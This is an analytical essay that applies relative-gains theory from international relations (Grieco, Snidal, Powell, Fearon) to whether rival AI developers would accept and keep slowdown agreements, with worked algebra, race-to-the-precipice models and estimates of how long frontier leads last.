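U is how much a party values the deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. The gap lowers U when the partner gains more and raises it when the party itself gains more. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

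Since k has no upper limit, it is hard to tell whether a value such as 3 is large. Multiplying out the brackets gives

U = (1 + k)V − kW.

Dividing by 1 + k then gives

V − rW, where r = k/(1 + k).

This r is the relative-gains weight. Dividing the value of every deal by the same positive number changes neither which deal a party prefers nor whether it prefers a deal to none, so both formulas lead to the same choices. A k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5, and a k of 3 to an r of 0.75. For r to reach 1, k would have to be infinite.

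A party accepts a deal if V − rW is above zero. When the partner also gains, V/W must exceed r. Suppose a joint project would bring developer A a gain of 1 and developer B a gain of 6. For A, V/W is one sixth, so A refuses if r is above about 0.17, which corresponds to a k above 0.2. B's ratio is 6, so B accepts at any r from 0 to 1. The gains from the shared testing facility were much more even. It saved A $30 million and B $50 million, so A would accept it at any r below 0.6.

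The ratio rule does not work when the rival loses from a deal, because W is then negative. The earlier scheme that would cost A $5 million and B $30 million is worth −5 + 30r to A, so A prefers it to no deal if r is above one sixth.

If both parties have the same r, each needs a certain minimum share of their combined gain. That minimum is r/(1 + r).

| Grieco's k | Weight r | Share of the combined gain that each party must exceed |
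|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Infinite | 1 | 50% |

Every row except the last leaves room for a deal, because an equal split gives both parties more than the minimum. The range of acceptable splits narrows as r rises and closes only when r reaches 1. When r is below 1, relative concern can block a deal only if the gains are unequal and the parties have no way, such as a side payment, to even them out.

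Grieco wrote that a state will decline a deal if it believes its partner will gain more, but Lieshout noticed that Grieco's formula doesn't always imply this. If the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, then U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout concluded that the formula does not adequately express the realist view. But the formula is more useful than Grieco's description for predicting what developers will do, because it allows for parties that mind a rival's gain without refusing every unequal deal.

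Lieshout's other complaint was that Grieco ignored the status quo. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The formula covers this case if V and W are measured as gains over having no deal. The value of a slowdown agreement then depends heavily on what each developer expects to happen without one.

Suppose a slowdown would cost A 6 in lost business and B 2. If A sees no danger in racing, the slowdown is worth −6 + 2r to A, which is negative at any r up to 1, so A refuses. If A thinks the extra safety is worth 10 to each developer, A's net gain is 4 and B's is 8, and A accepts if r is below 0.5. If the safety is worth 50 to each, the net gains are 44 and 48, and A accepts if r is below about 0.92. Evidence that convinced A of the danger could therefore help secure this agreement as much as a change in A's attitude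 to B.

### Keeping an agreement in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

A developer can prefer an agreement to no agreement and still intend to break it. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that relative concern impedes cooperation between two parties. We can see how by replacing each payoff in an ordinary game with a party's own payoff minus r times its rival's. The table does this for a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

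| What the developers do | A's payoff | B's payoff | Value to A | Value to A if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3r | 1.5 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 1 | 4 − r | 3.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2r | 1 |
| A slows down, B races | 1 | 4 | 1 − 4r | −1 |

If A and B play only once, both race at any r. If they play repeatedly, each can slow down as long as the other does and race forever after a breach. Whether this threat deters a breach depends on the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.8, a payoff of 10 is worth 8 now if it arrives in the next round and 6.4 if it arrives one round later. The discount factor is lower for a party that is impatient or thinks the game may end soon.

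If A races while B slows down, A gains (4 − r) − (3 − 3r) = 1 + 2r in the first round. Both developers race in every later round, and A loses (3 − 3r) − (2 − 2r) = 1 − r each time. Relative concern therefore makes A more likely to cheat. It increases the first-round gain because A also values the harm to B, and it reduces the later losses because B is harmed too.

If d is the discount factor, one unit in every later round is worth d/(1 − d) today. A keeps the agreement if the later losses are at least as large as the immediate gain:

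(1 − r) × d/(1 − d) ≥ 1 + 2r

Solving for d gives

d ≥ (1 + 2r)/(2 + r).

At r = 0, the discount factor must be at least 0.5. At r = 0.5, A gains 2 by cheating and loses only 0.5 in each later round, so the discount factor must be at least 0.8. At r = 1, it would have to be 1, so A would have to value the distant future as much as the present and be certain the game would never end.

In AI, the chance that the rivalry will end may matter more than impatience. Suppose a round lasts a year, and a developer values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's. If the developer is certain the rivalry will continue, its discount factor is 0.9, and it will keep the agreement if r is at most 0.73. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the rivalry will end within the year, its discount factor falls to 0.72, and r can be at most 0.34. If the chance is 50 per cent, the factor is 0.45, and the developer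 will cheat even if it does not mind its rival's gains.

Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues that if one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there will be no second round in which to retaliate. A developer that expected to win outright by breaking a slowdown would not be deterred by the threat of future racing.

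The calculation also assumes a constant discount factor, which Lieshout would drop. This assumption fits AI poorly if developers expect a few critical years in which most of the advantage goes to whoever is ahead. They might keep an agreement until those years came and then break it. A shorter detection lag, however, makes cooperation easier to sustain, because the other party can retaliate sooner and each round is shorter.

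Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a high discount factor makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach. Parties that care a great deal about the future have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will have to live with the agreement for a long time.

Relative concern makes holding out even more tempting. Suppose A could delay the agreement for one round of racing and then get 3.5 a round instead of 3, leaving B with 2.5. If r is 0, A loses 1 from the delay and gains an extra 0.5 a round afterward. If r is 0.5, A loses only 0.5 and gains an extra 0.75 a round. Two developers who care about relative position might therefore argue for a long time over a slowdown that both would have kept to once they agreed to it.

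### When an assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma

Snidal found that relative concern matters much less if the parties were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In an assurance game, for example, each developer might get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and the other gets 3.

If B slows down, slowing down is worth 4 − 4r to A and racing is worth 3 − r, so slowing down is at least as good for A when r is at most one third. Above one third, A prefers to race whatever B does, and a joint slowdown is no longer an equilibrium (an outcome that neither party wants to leave on its own). Both developers would still prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

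The ratio rule gives the same threshold. If A races while B slows down, A loses 1 and B loses 3 compared with a joint slowdown. A finds this worthwhile if it values each unit B loses at more than a third of a unit of its own. If a joint slowdown were worth 10 to each developer instead of 4, A would lose 7 and B would lose 9, and the threshold would rise to 0.78. A joint slowdown can therefore withstand more rivalry when both developers gain more from it.

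Relative concern makes a deal harder to reach even when r is well below the threshold. At r = 0, A slows down if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. At r = 0.2, A needs to be 75 per cent confident, and at r = 0.3 about 93 per cent.

The next table compares the discount factors needed to sustain cooperation in the two games. A zero means that cooperation is an equilibrium even if the parties play only once.

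| Weight r | Starting from the prisoner's dilemma | Starting from the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At r = 0.5, both pairs of developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but the pair that started in an assurance game needs far less patience to cooperate, because a developer in that pair still gives up some of its own payoff when it races alone. This advantage shrinks as r rises and disappears at r = 1.

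These results also offer some support to realists, who often treat international politics as a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal acknowledges that relative concern between two parties is an important justification for doing so. For AI developers, it is therefore worth establishing which game their absolute payoffs create before estimating r. If a developer would do badly by racing alone, judged only by its own payoff, an agreement could hold even if the developers cared a good deal about relative gains.

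### What a pure share-seeker would accept

A developer that cares only about its share of compute loses nothing from a slowdown that leaves shares unchanged. Suppose developer A has 60 units of compute and developer B has 40. Without a deal, both would triple their compute within a year, to 180 and 120. Under a deal to slow down, both would increase their compute by half, to 90 and 60. A would end the year with half as much compute as it would have had without the deal, but its share would be 60 per cent either way.

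A developer that wanted compute to serve its customers would mind losing those 90 units. A pure share-seeker would therefore resist this slowdown less than a developer that cared only about its own profit would, even though the share-seeker is the more competitive company.

But the same slowdown cuts A's lead over B from 60 units to 30. If A cared about the size of its lead instead of its share, it would object, and B would be pleased. The weight r = 1 describes a pure share-seeker only if we measure gains and losses proportionally. By that measure, each developer loses half of what it would have had, so neither gains relative to the other.

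A freeze on shares can also change what each developer would otherwise have had. If OpenAI and Anthropic started from Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 and their compute grew as fast as their spending, threefold and fourfold a year respectively, Anthropic's share of their combined compute would rise from 41 to 48 per cent in a year. Under a freeze, Anthropic would lose that gain of 7 percentage points. Similarly, Miller counts the 1993 border agreement between China and India as a relative loss for India, because it confirmed the existing line and India had wanted more.

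A pure share-seeker might also sign a slowdown without intending to keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a joint slowdown and a joint race are both worth 0 to a party with r = 1, while racing alone is worth 3. Such a developer has no objection to signing, but it gains by cheating if the other party complies. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it will comply, and the threat that others will resume racing does not deter it, because a joint race is no worse for it than a joint slowdown.

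The same indifference would extend to a catastrophe. If both developers lost 100 in one, each would value the outcome at −100 + 100r. At r = 1 this is 0, so neither would give up anything to prevent it. At r = 0.9, a developer that could save both of them would give up at most 10 to do so, and at r = 0.5 at most 50.

A value of r = 1 is implausible as a full description of any developer's leaders, because it implies that they would be indifferent to their own destruction as long as their rivals were destroyed too. Values close to 1 are only slightly more plausible. People who claim that a company cares only about winning are usually talking about its market position, not whether its staff survive.

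A developer might instead have a high r for business and a low one for safety. In the earlier example, a slowdown cost A 6 and B 2 in business and gave each a safety benefit worth 10. If A's r is 0.8 for both business and safety, A values the slowdown at 4 − 0.8 × 8 = −2.4 and refuses. If A's r is 0.8 for business and 0 for safety, A values the business losses at −6 + 0.8 × 2 = −4.4 and the safety benefit at the full 10, for a total of 5.6, and accepts. Estimating r from a company's commercial conduct could therefore understate its willingness to slow down.

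### The objections of 1993

Grieco did not accept Snidal's results. Two years later, he debated them with Snidal and the political scientist Robert Powell in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), which also covered a separate model by Powell. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments rather than confront them. He thought Powell's model was more constructive but complained that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

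Snidal replied with an additional proof that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, did not depend on the assumptions that concerned Grieco. The proof supports his claim about larger groups more than it applies to the two-party case, where he had already agreed with the realists that relative concern impedes cooperation. For two developers, the practical disagreement is about how high r is and which game they start from, and a proof cannot settle either.

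Powell's reply in the exchange addressed the value of different assumptions about preferences and constraints rather than attacking Snidal, but his general argument applies to any model that begins by assigning a party a value of r. Miller explains it with a comparison to economics. Economists assume that a firm wants profit under both competition and monopoly, and they attribute the difference in its behaviour to its situation. In the dispute over relative gains, each camp instead started from a different assumption about what states want and derived different behaviour from it. Evidence about behaviour could not easily settle which assumption to make.

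In later work, Powell argued that the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause. In his view, how much a state minds another's gains depends on how threatening its surroundings are, so r is something to explain and not a fixed trait. Niou and Ordeshook similarly argued in *Less Filling, Tastes Great* that assigning goals to states only redescribes the strategic environment, and that theorists should build specific models of that environment instead.

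The algebra gives the same threshold whether r comes from fear or from a dislike of losing, so these criticisms do not affect it. But they do make an r estimated from past conduct less reliable, because fear changes with the danger, while a dislike of losing may not. Game theorists call such a dislike spite, which *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* defines as intrinsically valuing reductions in other agents' fitness (their evolutionary success).

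Lieshout made r depend on the parties' situation in this way. In his model, r is highest between parties close in power, because even a small gain by one can threaten the other, and lower when one party is far stronger. It also falls as the parties come to rely on a successful arrangement, because each party has invested so much in the arrangement that it pays more attention to its own payoff.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had nearly equal estimated compute at the end of 2025, so if Lieshout is right, each should mind the other's gains more than SpaceXAI's. But a developer might reasonably fear a much smaller rival if a single breakthrough could put that rival permanently ahead. The developer's r would then depend less on the present gap in compute than on how long a lead in AI lasts and what the leader can do with it.

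## Judging whether a lead can become lasting dominance

A developer that cares only about its own future may still refuse a deal because it fears what a rival could do with the rival's share of the gains. Whether that fear is justified in AI depends largely on whether a small lead tends to grow.

### How a loss today becomes a danger tomorrow

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face. In Powell's two-period model, states care only about absolute gains, but what they gain in the first period affects their strength in the second. If the stronger state can then use force without losing much, a state will turn down a beneficial deal that would make its partner stronger. If using force would bring large enough losses, the gap is harmless and the two can cooperate again.

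In a simple example, A and B each earn 2 units in the first period and 4 in the second if they make no deal. A deal would raise their first-period earnings to 3 for A and 5 for B. In the second period, either side can attack. The winner then takes all 8 units, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. Without the deal, the two are equally strong, so neither would gain by attacking, but with it B would win 70 per cent of the time.

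Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.5. B expects 0.7 × 8 − 0.5 = 5.1 from attacking and 4 from keeping the peace, so it attacks. A expects 0.3 × 8 − 0.5 = 1.9 in the second period. Its total is 4.9 with the deal and 6 without it, so it refuses. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 2 instead, B expects 3.6 from attacking and keeps the peace. A then gets a total of 7 with the deal and accepts.

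A's own r is 0 whether force is cheap or costly. When force is cheap, the deal is worth −1.1 to A, the same as it would be to a party with an r of 0.7 that considered only the first period. An observer who saw only the first-period gains, 1 for A and 3 for B, would therefore think A minded B's success. When force is costly, the apparent r is 0.

B's ability to attack also hurts B itself. B would earn 9 from the deal if it could commit to peace, but it earns 6 without the deal. Its promise of peace is worthless because it would have no reason to keep it once it was stronger. Raising B's cost of attacking above 1.6 would make the deal possible without changing how the parties divide the first-period gains.

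In place of conquest, a leading AI company might use its advantage to start a price war or buy up scarce chips. A government might use superior AI for cyberattacks. A developer's r should be low if the leader would lose more than it gained from such moves, and high if it could make them with little loss.

### Gains that accumulate

John Matthews argued in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) that relative gains matter when they are cumulative, meaning that an advantage in one round makes the next easier to win. A small gap is then worth resisting even if it does no harm yet.

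Suppose developer A has 60 units of compute and developer B has 40, a ratio of 1.5, and each round raises this ratio to a power that measures the strength of the feedback. If the power is 1.2, the ratio grows to about 1.63 after one round. If it is 1, the ratio stays the same, and if it is below 1, B catches up.

| Strength of feedback | A's share now | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
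| 0.8 | 60% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.2 | 60% | 73% | 92% |

If A and B start with equal shares and a deal gives A one extra percentage point, that point grows to about six after ten rounds at a strength of 1.2 but shrinks to a tenth of a point at 0.8. Whether B should care about the deal's effect on shares therefore depends on the strength, which neither side can easily observe.

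*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) analyzes what happens when parties can bargain as their strength changes. In its model, two states divide territory, and the current division determines each state's chance of winning a later war. In every period, one state proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or fights a costly war that eliminates one of them.

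If extra territory has little effect on the odds of winning, the states reach a stable and roughly equal division from almost any starting point. If it has a large effect, the state that starts with more eventually eliminates the other, or nearly does. It can do this without a war by making a series of small demands, each of which the weaker state would rather grant than fight over.

In Fearon's model, war can break out if a state's strength jumps at some point, for example when it gains the far side of a mountain range. The weaker state may prefer to fight before the jump because its rival cannot commit to making no further demands afterwards. Fearon suggests that firms bargaining over market shares might face a similar problem if a larger share helps a firm in a price war.

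A developer that could fully automate AI research might jump far ahead of its rivals. A rival that expected this would have reason to break a slowdown agreement beforehand, even if it had been content with the terms while the developer was only slightly ahead. Negotiators therefore need to know how much power each extra unit of compute brings, and whether there is a threshold beyond which it brings far more.

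### Whether compute produces more compute

A lead in compute would grow only if it sped up research, the research produced better models, and those models earned enough revenue to buy more compute. This loop would also have to work better for the leader than for its rivals, because no developer would gain on another if all of them became three times as productive.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up the work of building AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic believes this overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks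 the true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude has also become much better at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so these speedups do not carry over to the training of large models.

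The evidence that AI can choose its own research directions is weaker. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

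Anthropic also examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, judged that Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64 per cent of them. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are therefore still some way from replacing the people who decide what to try.

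The tasks that remain slow limit the total speedup, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80 per cent took no time, the whole job would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already found that its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it and its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.

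Full automation would remove the limit on labour but make compute more important. In the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, doubling research compute with the same staff speeds up software progress by 37 per cent. If AI systems did all the research, doubling compute would also double the labour, which would double the speed of progress. On the December 2025 estimates, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic in the speed of software progress would rise from 19 to 46 per cent if both used their compute in the same way.

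Even an advantage of 46 per cent would take time to become dominance. If the two companies started level and Anthropic doubled the efficiency of its methods in a year, OpenAI would improve its own about 2.75-fold and end the year 38 per cent ahead. Anthropic could close some of that gap by learning OpenAI's methods from publications or from people who changed jobs. The lead would grow over time only if OpenAI found new methods faster than Anthropic learned its existing ones.

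The link from revenue back to compute looks strong. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed large compute expansions with Amazon and Google. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent that year, so smaller developers had to pay more for compute. Epoch AI considers demand from Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

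In Epoch AI's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI together go from 20 to about 80 per cent of the world's compute within five years. At that rate, their combined share would pass 100 per cent after about five years and seven months, so its growth has to slow before then.

Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and expects growth to slow once the leaders have absorbed most of the world's supply. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Shortages of chips and electricity would limit the leaders at about the time each could expand only by taking supply from the other.

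In this scenario, Anthropic and OpenAI would dominate smaller developers but not necessarily each other. With 40 per cent of compute each, they would be as evenly matched as they were with 10 per cent each. A third developer would have the strongest reason to fear a slowdown that let such growth continue, and the two firms would have less reason to fear each other.

Recent history also counts against a strong loop. OpenAI started the AI boom with ChatGPT in 2022 and reportedly spent more than twice as much as Anthropic on cloud compute in both 2024 and 2025, yet Anthropic overtook it in revenue in 2026. If leads in compute had accumulated quickly, OpenAI's should have been much harder to overcome. Epoch AI adds that models anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, are not too far behind in quality.

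That experience comes from a period when people still directed the research, and forecasters disagree about how much longer they will. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. The researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

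These forecasts imply quite different values of r. A developer that expected full automation next year would have good reason to resist even a small gain by a close rival. One that expected it in 2040 would have many years to copy the rival's methods and buy more chips, so the same gain should worry it much less. Two developers with the same goals could therefore disagree about whether to sign an agreement.

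### How a lead affects safety in a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take, from none to full. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. Disaster is certain if the winner took no precautions and is avoided if it took full precautions.

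A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins as long as the result is safe. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Enmity (e) can be high without any ill will. If the loser of a safe race would get a fifth as much as the winner, a developer with no ill will (r = 0) has an e of 0.8. If the loser would get four fifths as much, e is 0.2. In the second case, a developer with an r of 0.5 would value winning at 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and losing at 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, so its e would be 0.5. Sharing the benefits of AI more widely would therefore make the race safer even if the developers' attitudes stayed the same.

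Suppose both teams know that A's capability exceeds B's by Δ. If A wins with a safety level of s, B's payoff is (1 − e)s. B can overtake A only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which would then be its chance of avoiding disaster. B has no reason to do this as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

A therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. The table shows the resulting probability of disaster.

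| A's lead (Δ) | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

When the teams are level, even mild enmity leads them to abandon all precautions, because either could win by taking slightly fewer than the other. The model's exact percentages are not very informative, because it assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. The model is more useful for showing that a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, and that the leader needs a larger lead to take the same precautions when enmity is higher.

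Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every team knows every other team's capability, the average gap between the top two teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. When e is 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. Snidal found that having more parties makes relative gains less of an obstacle to cooperation, but in the Armstrong model it makes the race more dangerous if cooperation fails.

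The danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and an e of 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows either team's capability and 67 per cent if both teams know both. Teams that know they are close can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race. Evaluators who reported each developer's progress to its rivals could therefore do harm if no agreement limited the race. They could instead check each company's precautions without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

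*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a similar choice between safety and performance for rival states. A large lead may be less reassuring in such a race than in the model above, where B knows exactly how far behind it is and stops trying once it cannot profitably win. A real laggard may still have a small chance of winning and decide to gamble on it.

Suppose a laggard has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it is careful, and a 30 per cent chance if it accepts a 50 per cent risk of disaster should it win. The leader, if it wins, does so safely. At an e of 1, the laggard places no value on the leader's victory, so caution is worth 0.10 and the gamble 0.15, and it gambles. At an e of 0.5, it values the leader's safe victory half as much as its own, so caution is worth 0.55 and the gamble 0.50, and it is careful.

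Two evenly matched developers might be more careful than this laggard. If the same gamble raised a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, the gamble would lower its payoff from 0.50 to 0.35 even at an e of 1, because the developer would be risking a victory it already had a good chance of achieving. A wide lead is therefore safest when the developer behind can expect to do tolerably well after losing. If losing would ruin that developer, the leader's caution may not be enough.

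### What a speed limit would cost the leader

We can now test Amodei's claim that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. According to ABC News, he was discussing a speed limit on recursive self-improvement between the United States and its adversaries, but the same reasoning applies to two companies.

Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and each doubles its capability every three months until it reaches a threshold where AI takes over the research. After that, its capability doubles every month. A crosses the threshold first and doubles three times before B gets there, so A is eight times as capable as B when B crosses. If a speed limit allowed only one doubling every two months after the threshold, A would be 2.8 times as capable as B at that point.

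The speed limit leaves A three months ahead, but A loses most of the extra capability that those three months would have brought. If an eightfold advantage would let A disable B's computer systems or take nearly all its customers, while a 2.8-fold advantage would not, A has given up that power and removed B's main reason to fear it.

Amodei's claim therefore holds for a leader that wants to stay ahead and be safe from attack, but not for one that hopes to win outright. The claim is also in tension with Amodei's warning that recursive self-improvement could advance faster than our ability to understand and control AI systems. The faster self-improvement would be if nothing limited it, the more a short head start matters.

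The limit hurts A much more if only A obeys it. B would double its capability every month after crossing the threshold, compared with every two months for A, and would catch up three months after crossing. A joint limit keeps A the same number of months ahead, but under a unilateral limit of the same strength, A would lose its lead within half a year of its own crossing. A joint limit also weakens the incentive to cut precautions, because a developer already at the maximum speed gains nothing by skipping safety work.

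The limits being discussed in late 2026 are far milder than this. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time. The wait delays the model's use in developing its successors, but Anthropic can still earn revenue from the model and buy more compute.

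Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay AI progress. If developers applied a 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions. Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

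If a rival that was level with Anthropic did not wait, Anthropic would reach the white-collar milestone about four weeks after the rival. That delay is modest, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the safety benefit is just as modest. He compares the proposal to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where capabilities became critical, in which case six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

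Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. A leader that slowed down alone for that long would lose its lead, so it would need an agreement with the rivals most likely to overtake it.

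## Accounting for developers outside the agreement

Any slowdown agreement will leave some developers outside, at least at first. International relations theory has an encouraging result about deals that cover only part of a group and make their members stronger. A slowdown holds its members back, which reverses the result.

### Why outsiders make trade easier and a slowdown harder

With only two developers, one can improve its relative position only if the other's worsens. Snidal showed that concern about relative gains matters much less when there are more than two competitors. If two of several rivals trade, one may gain more than the other, but both gain relative to the rivals that don't take part.

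Suppose each developer values a deal at its own gain minus r times the average gain of all the other developers. The shared testing facility saved A $30 million and B $50 million. If A and B are the only developers, A refuses the deal when r is above 0.6. If there are also three developers that do not take part, the average gain of A's four rivals is $12.5 million, so the deal is worth 30 − 12.5r million dollars to A, which is positive even when r is 1. Each of the three nonparticipants values the deal at −20r million dollars, so each has a reason to arrange a deal of its own.

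The calculation assumes that A minds all its rivals' gains equally. If A minds only B's gains, developers outside the agreement don't affect its decision, and it still refuses above 0.6. Snidal accepted that concern about relative gains can still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate, and frontier AI has only a few leading developers.

In a slowdown, members give up some progress while outsiders share the extra safety and keep advancing. The following derivation is an original extension of Snidal's reasoning and does not come from his article. Let there be n developers, k of which join. Each member pays a cost c, and every developer, member or not, gains a safety benefit b. A member's own gain is b − c. Of its n − 1 rivals, k − 1 also pay c, so the rivals' average gain is

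b − c(k − 1)/(n − 1).

The member prefers the agreement to none if

(b − c) − r[b − c(k − 1)/(n − 1)] > 0.

For r below 1, this means

b/c > [1 − r(k − 1)/(n − 1)]/(1 − r).

The table shows the value that b/c must exceed when there are five developers.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 4 |

Suppose the slowdown costs each member 10 and benefits every developer by 25, member or not, and r is 0.8. If all five developers join, each gains 15 and so do its rivals, so the agreement is worth 15 − 0.8 × 15 = 3 to each. If one stays out, a member still gains 15, but its rivals gain 17.5 on average, and the value falls to 1. If two stay out, the rivals' average is 20 and the value is −1. The remaining three would then prefer no agreement, even though each still gains 15.

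The threshold can also be written as

1 + [r/(1 − r)] × (n − k)/(n − 1).

Here r/(1 − r) is the sensitivity coefficient in Grieco's formula, and (n − k)/(n − 1) is the fraction of a member's rivals that stay out. At r = 0.8 the coefficient is 4, so a member with a quarter of its rivals outside the pact needs a benefit of more than twice its cost. If two developers with this r make a pact, each needs a benefit greater than its cost when they are alone in the industry, more than three times its cost when there is one outsider, and more than four times its cost when there are three. Outsiders therefore make the pact harder to accept, although they made the testing facility easier to accept.

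The formula holds b fixed, but a slowdown with fewer members would probably improve safety less. If each of the five members in the example contributed 5 of the total benefit of 25, one departure would cut the benefit to 20, and the other four would be indifferent between keeping the agreement and having none. The real thresholds are therefore harder to meet than the table shows.

Free-riding is a separate problem because the threshold only shows whether a member prefers the agreement to no agreement, not whether it would rather stay out while the others slow down. With b fixed, a developer that leaves saves 10 and still receives 25, whatever its r. An agreement that passes the threshold still needs some way to stop members from leaving or cheating.

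The formula also treats all outsiders as equal competitors. Most actual outsiders are behind the likely members, and how much they matter depends on how far behind they are and whether they could overtake the members.

### The developers outside and how far behind they are

The most capable developers outside the agreement are Chinese, and some of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days such models lagged behind proprietary models in reaching the same scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

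Other estimates are somewhat larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the writer Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. David Sacks gave the same range in June, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

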